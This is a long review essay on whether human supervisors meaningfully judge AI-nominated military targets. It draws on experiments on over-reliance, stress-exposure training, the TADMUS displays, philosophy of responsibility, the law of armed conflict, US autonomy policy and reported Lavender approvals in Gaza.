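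In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when software limits a supervisor's choices. Their 274 online participants watched videos from an autonomous delivery drone in ten critical situations. In each, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six actions available or greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine situations, it never removed the correct action. In the last, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before rating their responsibility.

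People with only one available action felt less responsible than any other group. They also felt they had understood less and contributed less to the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ reliably between people with two, four and six options. People with one option decided faster and more accurately, as one would expect when that option was correct nine times out of ten. Cutting the options from six to two did not reliably improve accuracy.

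People rarely used their right to refuse, doing so in less than 2% of 2,800 decisions. The counts for the four groups add up to 50 refusals, although the paper's discussion gives 44. The group with one option refused the most, 22 times, but still accepted almost everything, including in the final situation, where the AI had left them no option that worked.

A supervisor in a targeting cell who can only approve or refuse one nomination resembles the group with a single action. But refusing a nomination prevents the attack, so it is a real alternative, whereas refusing in the drone task did nothing to save the drone. Whether supervisors see it that way probably depends on what happens to them when they refuse. If they must explain each refusal in writing but not each approval, they may come to see approval as the only practical choice.

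Another interpretation is that the lower responsibility ratings were accurate, because people who had only one action to choose from had less influence over the crash. The problem would then lie with an organisation that held them fully responsible anyway.

### What military volunteers do with a machine's advice

Most research on over-reliance uses civilians, and military training could make people either more obedient to a machine or more critical of it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. They gave a first answer, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst in most rounds, and could then change their answer.

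The experiment limited participants to ten or seven seconds per picture. But the researchers varied the time limit together with how much of the aircraft participants could see, so the results cannot isolate the effect of the time limit.

In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. In trials where it was wrong, the rates estimated from the researchers' statistical model were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%).

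Kahn and colleagues suggest that training and familiarity with AI may protect cadets from over-reliance. But the cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in practice rounds. The civilians identified 52%, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The difference in over-reliance remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which strengthens their case, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill. The groups also took part three years apart, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

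The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that distrust was much more common than over-reliance. The true rate of distrust is probably much lower, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice in total, and the analysis contains 516. If trials with agreement were included, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

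Kahn and colleagues also present the Vincennes as a case of distrust, in which Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected that identification. The 1988 inquiry supports only part of this account. The crew overlooked accurate data, but they identified the aircraft themselves, so there was no machine recommendation to reject.

The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence that participants were averse to the AI's advice, especially when an attack could cause high collateral damage. Explaining the AI's output reduced this aversion. According to a reader's summary under Schneier's post, both experiments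 compared the AI with human analysts, and participants with more vengeful feelings towards the enemy approved more strikes.

The finding is evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically approve whatever a machine proposes, but it does not show that they catch its mistakes. Suppose personnel approve 80% of correct nominations and 30% of wrong ones from a human analyst, but 70% and 20% from an AI. Their sensitivity (d′) is about 1.4 in both cases, so they distinguish correct nominations from wrong ones equally well. Only their criterion differs, in that they are more reluctant to approve any nomination from the AI.

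Behaviour in a study may also differ from behaviour in a war. Another reader commenting on Schneier's post contrasts the results with the paper's passage on Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected fighters. The passage cites reports that operators approved some of Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. If those reports were right, volunteers who know that researchers are watching may be more sceptical than operators working through a long list. Kahn and colleagues, however, think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept, which would mean the important choice came before any individual approval.

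Civilian results can look very different. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* describes two experiments in which people controlled a simulated armed drone. The AI's advice swayed their decisions, even though it was random and the researchers had warned them that the AI had limited abilities and could be wrong. This is compatible with the Israeli finding, because people can dislike machine advice in general and still change their minds when it contradicts a judgement they are unsure of.

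A system that is usually right may pose a greater risk of over-reliance than one that often fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of over-reliance with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The AI at West Point was wrong in half of the conditions, and Johnson's was wrong in 30% of cases. Supervisors of a system that is right 95% of the time would have much less reason to stay alert, so these experiments may underestimate how readily they would follow its mistakes.

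### Threat, deadline and machine nomination together

None of the experiments on AI advice described here put participants in physical danger, and the experiments in which police officers and soldiers were threatened with plastic balls or electric shocks did not include recommendations from a machine. Evidence on how a ship's crew under attack would decide, with a minute to approve a target identified by software, therefore has to come from separate studies of threat, deadlines and advice.

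Adding up the separate effects of stress and time pressure could give the wrong answer. Pursuit's *Stressed and rushed?* reports an experiment, without AI advice, in which stress did not affect decision quality when people had enough time. When time was short, stressed people noticed more of the available items but looked at each more briefly, and they answered "no" more often. An experiment that varied only stress or only the deadline would have missed this interaction.

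It is unclear whether threat would make a supervisor approve more nominations or fewer. The Navy trainees who expected tear gas deferred more to a partner, and people might defer to a machine in the same way. Threat also made police officers more ready to shoot, so a frightened supervisor might approve more nominations without trusting the software any more than usual. But in the experiment that Pursuit describes, people under both stress and time pressure gave more negative answers, and a supervisor who reacted like them would refuse more often.

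Researchers could build on existing shooting tasks. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian Army paper, describes simulated battlefield experiments from 2024 in which people decided, with or without labels from an AI, whether to shoot. A fuller experiment would separately vary the threat of pain, the deadline and whether a machine gives advice. The machine would nominate targets correctly in some trials and incorrectly in others, and the trials without advice would show which mistakes people make on their own.

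Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in how often people approve wrong nominations, researchers would need about 1,100 wrong nominations in each of two conditions, and more if decisions by the same person resemble one another. If the software was right 90% of the time, as a useful system might be, participants would have to judge about 11,000 nominations in each condition. Making the software wrong half the time would cut this to 2,200 but also teach participants to distrust it.

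## Stress training and displays built for pressure

A military can try to protect approval decisions from stress by training the people who make them or by changing what those people see on their screens. The US Navy tried both in its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. Other researchers have tested similar training on students, soldiers and police, but have more often measured whether trainees feel calmer than whether they get better at telling threats from non-threats.

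### The Navy programme

The Office of Naval Research sponsored TADMUS to find out how stress affects decisions in a ship's combat information centre and to reduce the harm. Navy researchers in Orlando worked mainly on training, while others in San Diego designed displays for the captain and Tactical Action Officer of a single ship facing many ambiguous aircraft near a coast. The displays were tested with experienced officers in a simulator, but some of the training experiments used simpler laboratory tasks.

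The main products of the TADMUS programme were a prototype display, team training and a method of stress training. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris also describe a self-paced computer course for use on board, which suited the Navy because it was moving training onto ships as budgets and crews shrank. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith set out plans for the programme's last stage, which was to produce guidelines for combining training with the new displays.

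### Three phases of stress exposure training

Stress exposure training teaches people about stress, gives them practice in coping skills and then has them rehearse the task under gradually stronger stressors. Driskell and Johnston, in *Stress Exposure Training*, adapted it from stress inoculation training, a phobia treatment from the early 1970s. In the original treatment, a skilled therapist works closely with one person, mainly to relieve anxiety. The adapted version is meant for ordinary instructors and aims to keep performance from falling under stress.

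In the information phase, trainees learn how they are likely to feel, what is likely to happen around them and what they can do about it. Someone who does not know that a pounding heart is normal may take it as a sign of disaster and focus on it instead of the task. Inzana and colleagues tested this phase alone with a computer-based decision task. Under high stress, people who had received all three kinds of information felt less anxious and made fewer errors than those given only general instructions. Driskell and Johnston note that giving trainees this much information conflicts with a common military habit of telling people only what they need to know.

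The skills phase depends on the job. An air-defence officer might practise returning to the display after an interruption, watching several contacts while listening to a voice circuit, and choosing which task to drop when there is too much to do. Officers need to practise doing these tasks at the same time, because even long practice at each one separately does not seem to help people combine them.

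Instructors may also use overlearning, which means continuing to drill a task after the trainee can do it. In a study by Schendel and Hagman, people who had overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun made 65% fewer errors eight weeks later than a comparison group. But overlearning can also lead people to repeat a practised response when it is no longer right. Drill in launching a missile makes the launch smoother even when the crew has mistaken its target, as the Patriot crew did in 2003.

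In the rehearsal phase, trainees use these skills under stress that increases with each exercise. Air-defence training could begin with a few contacts and plenty of time, then add competing voices, ambiguous aircraft and shorter deadlines. Severe stress at the start can interfere with learning, and Keinan found that stress training worked only when trainees experienced some success. But calm practice alone may not be enough, since ordinary training in an experiment by Zakay and Wooler improved people's decisions under normal conditions but not under time pressure.

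### Calmer trainees and better performance

The main evidence comes from *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996), a meta-analysis of 37 studies with 1,837 participants. The studies compared people who received stress inoculation training with people who did not, and measured anxiety about a particular task, such as an exam or a speech, anxiety in the moment (state anxiety), or performance.

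The researchers expressed each effect as a correlation, r, between receiving the training and doing better. If the trained and untrained groups are equal in size, the difference between their averages in standard deviations is

d = 2r/√(1 − r²).

The effect of training on performance was r = 0.30, or a d of about 0.62, so an average trained person would do better than about 73% of untrained people. The effect on task anxiety was r = 0.51, or a d of about 1.18, so an average trained person would be calmer than about 88% of untrained people.

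The table also shows what happened when trainees practised their coping skills by imagining the stressful situation or by acting it out.

| Outcome | Number of tests | Overall effect, r | Imagined practice, r | Acted-out practice, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less anxiety about the task | 19 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Less anxiety at the time | 40 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Better performance | 11 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

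Imagined practice reduced task anxiety more than acted-out practice did, but improved performance less. A navy that chose its training by asking trainees how calm they felt could therefore choose the less useful method. Extra sessions reduced anxiety further but did not improve performance any further.

The performance benefit would probably be smaller for a ship's crew than the overall figure, since many of the studies had selected unusually anxious people. Among people with normal anxiety, r for performance was 0.24, which means the average trained person did better than about 69% of untrained people. The benefit also shrank as training groups grew. If it kept shrinking in a straight line, it would disappear at about 15 trainees, but this trend is uncertain because it is based on so few tests. Only one of the 11 performance tests took place outside a laboratory.

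Driskell and Mullen (1995), in *Simulation and Training for Stress Environments*, similarly found that relaxation training, which teaches people to control their breathing and muscle tension, reliably reduced reported anxiety. There was too little evidence to tell whether it also improved performance, so a supervisor who feels calmer after the training may still mistake an airliner for a fighter.

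### New stressors and new tasks

Trainers cannot predict everything a crew will face, so training that helped only in rehearsed conditions would have limited value. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, tested whether the benefits of stress training lasted when conditions changed. In their first experiment, participants did a task under noise or time pressure, received stress training for that stressor, did the task again, and then faced the other stressor. In the second experiment, participants switched to a different task while the stress continued.

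Participants reported less stress and performed better after the training, and these gains held when either the stressor or the task changed. This suggests that they had learned a more general skill than ignoring one particular noise. However, Driskell and Johnston describe no untrained comparison group, so practice with the tests may explain some of the improvement. Switching from noise to a deadline in a laboratory is also a much smaller change than moving from a simulator to a ship under fire.

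*Stress effects on transfer from virtual environment flight training* (2009), a study from the Naval Postgraduate School, found that stress training in a simulator improved flying performance and reduced both reported stress and the body's response to it. In a second experiment, the benefit carried over to flying a real aircraft under stress. But flying an aircraft steadily is a different skill from judging whether another aircraft is hostile.

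Researchers have also studied whole units as well as individuals. Johnston and Patton followed squads through a series of resilience-training scenarios and examined whether team attitudes late in the training were related to learning. Improvement over such a series is encouraging but hard to attribute to the training, because squads also get better by repeating the exercises.

### Training police to look at the hands

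Gaze training directly targets the decision whether to shoot. In *Shoot or don't shoot?*, the German study of police cadets, Heusler and Sutter compared 90 minutes of gaze training with 90 minutes of traditional firearms practice. Cadets in both groups fired 30 live rounds. The gaze group learned to watch a suspect's hands and hips, practised on photographs of people holding different objects, and kept their pistols low to avoid blocking their view. The other group practised speed and precision on circles and squares.

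Before and after training, the cadets, carrying guns loaded with live ammunition, faced life-size videos of a suspect who drew either a pistol or something harmless, such as a passport. The results for the 60 cadets with complete data imply the following counts.

| | Gaze training, before | Gaze training, after | Firearms practice, before | Firearms practice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed suspects missed | 12 of 35 | 0 of 35 | 6 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
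| Harmless suspects shot | 11 of 35 | 3 of 35 | 10 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

The gaze group improved significantly more than the other group at shooting armed suspects (p = 0.033). Both groups shot far fewer harmless suspects after training, with no reliable difference between them. Heusler and Sutter attribute this shared improvement to a general training effect, perhaps from taking the first test.

Since the gaze group missed fewer armed suspects without shooting more harmless ones, its sensitivity (d′) probably improved more than the other group's. But each cadet made only one scored decision of each kind per test, and the researchers assigned whole classes to each kind of training. They also tested the cadets immediately after training, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted even a month. The experiment is less encouraging for a supervisor who worries mainly about attacking the wrong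 target, because gaze training had no clear advantage in preventing wrong shots.

Heusler and Sutter also cite a 2021 study by Biggs and colleagues in which military personnel who had undergone stress inoculation training were less likely to shoot an unarmed person. This result is more relevant than lower anxiety, but the trained personnel may have become more reluctant to shoot anyone, armed or not.

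### Teams and critical thinking

The Navy's researchers also tried to keep stressed team members from focusing on their own jobs and losing sight of the team's. Driskell, Salas and Johnston designed a short course with the same three phases. Team members learned how stress can harm teamwork, practised skills such as giving one another feedback, and then used those skills in a realistic simulation. Trained teams kept a broader view of the task and performed better under stress than untrained teams.

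This could help an air-defence operator who has read the altitude correctly but has not considered whether the captain knows it. But giving feedback in an exercise is easier than contradicting a captain in combat. The researchers also did not report whether team members corrected a mistaken identification.

Making crews closer may not achieve the same result. Driskell and Mullen found that more cohesive groups performed only slightly better, and good performance seemed to increase cohesion more than the reverse. Team-building exercises did improve performance, especially in small and newly formed groups.

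In an experiment by Johnston, Driskell and Salas, people taught to consider only a few options did better than people taught to review them all. This result seems to conflict with advice to think more critically. The experiment is probably the one Klein cites in defence of fast expert decisions.

The two kinds of training are compatible if critical thinking means a short, well-chosen check. An officer who suspects an attack should ask which available fact would most clearly show that the suspicion is wrong, and does not need to review every reading. If that fact is the aircraft's altitude, the officer can check it in seconds.

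The critical-thinking course that Cohen and colleagues gave Army officers did not reduce their confidence, but that does not show they became more accurate. Suppose 20 of 100 first assessments are wrong. If training leads officers to reverse 10 of those and 10 of the correct ones, they will still be right 80 times. To show a benefit, researchers would have to count both kinds of reversal in scenarios where the correct answer is known.

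### Displays that remember and show contrary evidence

The 1988 inquiry criticised displays that made the Vincennes crew work out an aircraft's climb or descent from memory. Morrison and colleagues found related problems when they tested experienced officers on existing displays. Officers mixed up similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033. They also attached past events to the wrong aircraft, or thought they had already taken an action against one aircraft when they had taken it against another.

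The researchers built a prototype that used data already available on the ship but presented more of it as pictures. They wanted to support officers' decisions without automating them. Several of its features address errors that the Vincennes crew made or may have made:

- A side view plots an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship, and replays its path whenever an officer selects it. It also shows the reach of the ship's weapons and the aircraft's.
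- An arrow beside the current data shows whether the aircraft is climbing, level or descending.
- A panel lists the evidence for and against the current assessment, what is still unknown, and what an officer must assume to accept it.
- Buttons for the most urgent aircraft run along the bottom of the screen, in order of priority. Part of a button changes colour when there is a new alert about that aircraft.

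The arrow removes much of the work of checking altitude. For example, an officer who completed each of the four steps of the old check 80% of the time would finish the whole check only 41% of the time. With an arrow, the only steps are looking and reading, so the figure would rise to 64%. The arrow doesn't help an officer who never looks at it.

The list of assumptions might help most when the data are incomplete. For example, an officer may have to assume that an aircraft is armed to treat it as a threat, and seeing this assumption written down could prompt the officer to send a friendly aircraft to look. On the USS Gettysburg, it would have been useful to list the assumption that the identification equipment was working. But the list of evidence depends on accurate readings, so a misaligned radar, like the one in the Flight 752 shootdown, could cause even a clear display to show false evidence.

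Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the prototype with eight expert teams. Each team worked through two scenarios with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added, in a balanced order. The scenarios simulated peacekeeping missions in which many aircraft, some highly ambiguous, appeared in a short time. Observers checked once a minute where the captain and Tactical Action Officer were looking, and found that they used the prototype 66% of the time on average.

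Teams using the prototype spent significantly less of their communication on clarifying the situation. They identified significantly more critical contacts early in the scenario and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. These benefits appeared under a heavy workload, but the experiment included no easier scenarios, so it could not show whether they grew or shrank as the work became harder.

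These gains are promising, but they do not show that officers became better at telling threats from non-threats. A team that treats more contacts of every kind as critical will identify more of the critical ones. If a team's d′ stayed at 1.5 while its criterion c fell from 0.3 to 0, it would identify 77% of critical contacts instead of 67%, but its false-alarm rate would also rise from 15% to 23%. Researchers would need to report both rates to show that the display improved discrimination.

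The experiment also tested the prototype as a whole, so the separate effects of the arrow, the path history and the list of evidence are unknown. Because the researchers added the prototype to the usual equipment, some of the benefit may have come from having more information on screen. The best separate support for showing uncertainty comes from Tolcott and his colleagues, who found that Army analysts were less biased when a display made clear how uncertain the enemy's position was.

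The effects of stress on attention give another reason to expect some benefit. If arousal favours whatever already stands out, as Mather and Sutherland propose, people under stress should notice a bold arrow more reliably than a small number. A display full of bold arrows and coloured alerts would lose this advantage because the symbols would compete for attention.

### From the simulator to combat

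Driskell and Johnston accept that trainees generally know they are safe, but argue that a good simulation can still feel real and that moderate stress teaches better than extreme stress. Both points may be true of learning, but neither shows how well people will use what they have learned when they believe a missile is about to hit them. In the police experiment, even small plastic balls changed how often officers shot people who were surrendering, so trainers should not assume that judgement learned without threat will stay the same under threat.

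Evidence from combat is old and mostly concerns how people felt. Janis found that Second World War aircrew who had received information about air attacks in advance had much milder stress reactions. When military researchers asked American veterans of the campaigns in Italy and North Africa what training they had lacked, the most common answer was training under realistic battle conditions. Neither result shows whether better-prepared people made fewer mistakes about what to attack.

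To test whether stress training improves decisions on real contacts, a navy would have to follow trained and untrained crews through deployments and compare their decisions. But withholding useful training from a crew going into danger would be hard to justify. Commanders could instead introduce a new course at different times on different ships and compare crews before and after they take it. But mistaken attacks are so rare that researchers would still have to study earlier steps, such as how often crews misidentify an aircraft and how quickly they correct the mistake.

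Skills also fade. Driskell and Mullen found that the extra retention from overlearning disappears after about five or six weeks, though more slowly for physical tasks. They recommended further training every three to four weeks. A crew trained only before leaving port could lose much of this benefit within the first two months of a patrol. Recognising contrary evidence is a mental task, so that skill may fade sooner than the physical skill of operating a console. Shipboard courses could help if they include practice with shortened deadlines and ambiguous contacts.

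### Learning to refuse a machine

None of the training trials described here taught people to refuse a machine's target nomination under a deadline. The police cadets learned to inspect a suspect for themselves, and the Navy teams learned to support one another. A supervisor reviewing a machine's nominations needs some of the same skills, but must also resist automatically accepting recommendations that are usually correct and may appear first on the screen.

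The TADMUS prototype came closest to giving people the means to do this. It assessed how threatening an aircraft was, but also listed the evidence against that assessment, which an officer could use to reject it. The experiment's main results concern communication, critical contacts and defensive actions, so they do not show how often officers rejected or accepted a wrong assessment.

Stress exposure training could be adapted for people who supervise software that nominates targets. In the information phase, supervisors could study the mistakes their software tends to make and learn that a short deadline can make people keep the answer they saw first. In the skills phase, they could practise one quick check for each kind of target, such as comparing the date of a building's record with a recent image, and practise refusing or asking for more time. In the rehearsal phase, instructors could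 mix wrong nominations with correct ones, then shorten the deadline and add noise or an impatient commander.

Transfer would be harder here than in the laboratory experiments, because a software update can change which mistakes the machine makes. Instructors would also have to score refusing a correct nomination as an error. If they counted only the wrong nominations that trainees caught, a trainee who refused every nomination would get a perfect score.

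## When a rapid approval counts as a judgment

A training score can show that a supervisor refuses wrong nominations more often than correct ones, but not whether a particular approval was the supervisor's own judgment or only a formality. This matters because laws and military policies hold people responsible for attacks on the assumption that somebody decided on them. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what such a decision has to involve.

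### Conscious weighing, trained intuition and earlier deliberation

On the most demanding view, a person judges only if they consciously weigh the reasons for and against an attack when approving it. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that whoever authorises lethal force has a duty to make a considered and informed decision before taking a life. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey has similarly argued that supervisors need time to deliberate about a target and a quick way to abort the attack.

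In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) use Kahneman's distinction between fast, mostly automatic thinking and slower, reflective thinking to argue for slow thought. They argue that people short of time tend to accept whatever fast thinking supplies. Reviewers can easily see a list of nominated targets, but finding a reason to reject one takes effort, so they may treat the list as all there is to know.

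Requiring conscious weighing would rule out many good decisions, including most of those the fire commanders made within a minute without comparing options. Weighing also doesn't guarantee that contrary evidence will affect the decision. The Army analysts had time to think, but most still became more confident after reading mixed intelligence reports.

Other philosophers accept a quick, unreflective decision if it responds to the right reasons. Peter Railton argues that skilled people can act for good reasons without stopping to deliberate. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder (2012) point out that people also deliberate for reasons, so if acting for a reason always required deliberating first, nobody could start deliberating.

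In a 1998 book on moral responsibility, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that to be responsive to reasons, a person must, roughly, recognise reasons regularly and be capable of acting on a contrary one in at least some circumstances. This standard is too weak for a weapons supervisor, because someone who would refuse to bomb a clearly marked hospital but approves everything else would meet it. A supervisor must respond to the ordinary facts that make a target nomination wrong, and can do so by intuition only where their experience has included reliable cues and clear feedback.

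People can also deliberate in advance. In his work on planning, Michael Bratman explains how someone can settle a question early and act on the answer later, reopening it only if they have cause. The military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher (2013) argue similarly that people using autonomous weapons can make the legally required value judgments before an attack, for example by limiting how much civilian harm a weapon may risk. A crew that switches Aegis to automatic engagement relies on this kind of deliberation.

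Planners who set rules in advance cannot foresee everything. The people who set the Patriot's criteria for hostile missiles had thought about the problem, but the criteria were broad enough to fit a British Tornado coming in to land. A final check can be short, but the operator has to consider whether this is the sort of case the planners had in mind.

Which account fits depends partly on the question being decided. Criteria and trained recognition may be enough to decide whether a fast object on a collision course is a missile. But whether an attack on a building would cause excessive civilian deaths depends on who is inside that day, so someone has to weigh that for each attack, though not necessarily in the last few seconds.

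### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is the proposed standard that people must have real, not merely formal, influence over the use of force. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it an influential philosophical definition that sets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the behaviour of the whole system, including its people, to vary with the relevant human reasons and the facts those reasons depend on. The tracing condition requires at least one person who helps design or use the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

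The Tornado shootdown failed the tracking condition because the Patriot's classification varied with the shape of an object's flight path and did not depend closely enough on whether the object was a missile. The loss of a US Navy F/A-18 eleven days later raises doubts about tracing. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) retells the event from an account by John Hawley, who studied Patriot for the Army. After the Tornado was lost, the Army kept launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before they fired. The tactical director then ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare, and the system engaged automatically. By Hawley's account, the director either did not know or did not remember that this would happen, so the order that preceded the launch was not a decision to shoot.

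These conditions apply to a system, whereas one person makes an approval decision. An attack could meet both conditions because a commander chose the target carefully, even if the last person to press a button hardly looked. The judgment would then be the commander's, and an organisation should not present the button press as a second, independent judgment.

### Four practical tests

An investigator cannot observe weighing or responsiveness directly, but four questions give usable evidence of them.

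A rapid approval counts as a judgment only if the supervisor saw the evidence against the nomination, because nobody can weigh evidence they haven't seen. If there was none, this requirement is met if the supervisor looked where it would have been. It is not met if the display shows only a label and a location, however long the supervisor looks at it.

An organisation can test whether a contrary fact would have changed supervisors' answers by showing them pairs of recorded nominations that differ in one important fact, such as a recent image of children in a yard. If supervisors approve 95% of the nominations without the image and 90% of those with it, the image changed the answer in only about five cases in 100.

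**Could the supervisor refuse or defer without penalty?** Amoroso and colleagues describe an imbalance in blame, in which an operator who wrongly overrides a machine may suffer for it personally, but one who accepts bad advice can blame the machine. Deferral matters too, because a supervisor who can't check a building tonight may be able to check it tomorrow.

**Do refusals occur?** Suppose that a share w of nominations are wrong and that the supervisor catches a share s of those, never refusing a correct one. The chance of seeing no refusals in n nominations is

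(1 − ws)ⁿ.

If 10% of the software's nominations are wrong and the supervisor catches half of those, the chance of 100 approvals in a row is only 0.6%. If 1% are wrong, the chance is 61%. A record without refusals is therefore strong evidence of poor checking when the software is often wrong, but weak evidence when it is rarely wrong, unless the organisation deliberately includes some nominations it knows to be wrong.

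A supervisor who passes all four tests can still make a mistaken judgment and kill the wrong people, and one who fails them may approve only lawful attacks if the software happens to be right.

### Four seconds, twenty seconds and four minutes

The number of seconds limits what a supervisor can check but does not settle whether they are judging.

| Time | What fits into it | When it may be a judgment | When it is a formality |
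|---|---|---|---|
| Four seconds | Reading a label and glancing at one picture | The object meets criteria the crew understand, and someone is watching for exceptions | A building appears with a label and nothing else |
| Twenty seconds | One prepared check | Others have verified the target, and the check looks for the likeliest remaining error | The check could not reveal that error |
| Four minutes | Comparing two sources, asking a colleague | The supervisor looks for contrary evidence | The supervisor hears the same label repeated |

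A ship's crew with four seconds to stop an incoming missile has no time to form a new judgment, but it can be carrying out one it made earlier, when it chose the conditions for firing. The cadets and officers in the Belgian drone experiment almost never attacked in the clearly unjustified scenarios, and the four-second deadline had no reported effect on attack rates. But those scenarios gave them the decisive facts, and four seconds would not have been enough to discover that a record was ten years old.

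Whether a 20-second approval counts as a judgment depends almost entirely on what the supervisor checks. Comparing the date of a building's record with a recent image could change the decision, because the image might show that the building has since become a school. Confirming that the coordinates match the form would not reveal that change.

The captain of the Vincennes had about four minutes to decide. He never saw that the aircraft was climbing, and he gave little weight to the officer who suggested it was a commercial flight. But he could refuse to fire, and he did hold fire at 20 miles after noticing that the supposed fighter had emitted no radar signals, which suggests that a contrary fact could influence him. His decision was probably a judgment, although having four minutes did not keep him from relying on false reports.

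### What the law asks

The law of armed conflict sets no minimum time for approving an attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and if they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

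Which checks are feasible depends on how much time there is to decide. A crew with one minute before impact can't send a drone to look, but a headquarters planning to hit a fixed building usually can. If a commander caused the time shortage by setting a quota or employing too few reviewers, it is hard to argue that a second look was impossible.

Courts judge a decision on the information available when the person made it. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the destruction of property in northern Norway, because he had honestly believed that Soviet troops were about to attack. This standard protects people who make reasonable mistakes, but it doesn't excuse ignoring available information. In the Galić case in 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after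 making reasonable use of that information.

Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, applies the same idea to software. He told Lyngaas, for the May 2026 CNN report *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. A supervisor may therefore lawfully rely on other people's checks without repeating all the earlier work, but needs some basis for believing that somebody did it.

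### Whether the American directive has changed

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, revised in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level differs between weapons and situations. The standard leaves room for deliberation before the approval itself and does not imply that an approval must take any particular number of seconds.

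The directive may also not cover the software that nominates targets, because it applies to weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should expand to include software that combines sensor data and selects targets. Without that change, a military could comply with the directive while its supervisors approve a machine-made target list too quickly to read it.

The 2023 version was still in force when Lyngaas reported in May 2026. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The order concerns respect for the chain of command and faster adoption of AI, and does not require the department to keep the phrase about human judgment. In late July, Tan was still arguing in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need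 an Overhaul* (2026) that the definitions should be updated.

The deadline passed on 3 September. No replacement is publicly known as of early October 2026, but the department may have issued one without publicizing it. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without an announcement.

Congress may write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill in June that would do this. The draft also refers to "ultimate human responsibility". If the bill became law, the department could not drop the phrase, but "appropriate" would be as open to interpretation as it is now.

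### The reported 20 seconds in Gaza

The best-known figure for a rapid approval is about 20 seconds. It comes from interviews with anonymous intelligence sources that the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published in 2023 and 2024, which Amoroso and colleagues summarise. One source said that reviewers often acted only as a "rubber stamp" for the suspects that Lavender marked. The source reported spending that long on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. The magazines also reported that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

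If that account is accurate, the approvals fail most of the tests. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and ten of the wrong ones name women. A check on sex alone would remove those ten and leave 90 wrong nominations among 990, so the error rate would fall only from 10% to 9.1%. Evidence that a man was a civilian would not change the reviewer's decision, because the reviewer was not looking for it.

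Another source described an office that worked like a factory and judged its staff by how many targets they produced. Automation had reportedly increased output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. That increase covers target production in general, so it should not be combined with the 20-second figure, which one person gave for Lavender. But if managers rewarded output this way, reviewers had reason to think that refusing a target would count against them.

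The Israeli military disputes the account. It said in 2024 that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reports. Outsiders have no logs that could settle the dispute, so the 20-second figure is still one anonymous person's description of their own practice rather than an average for the army.

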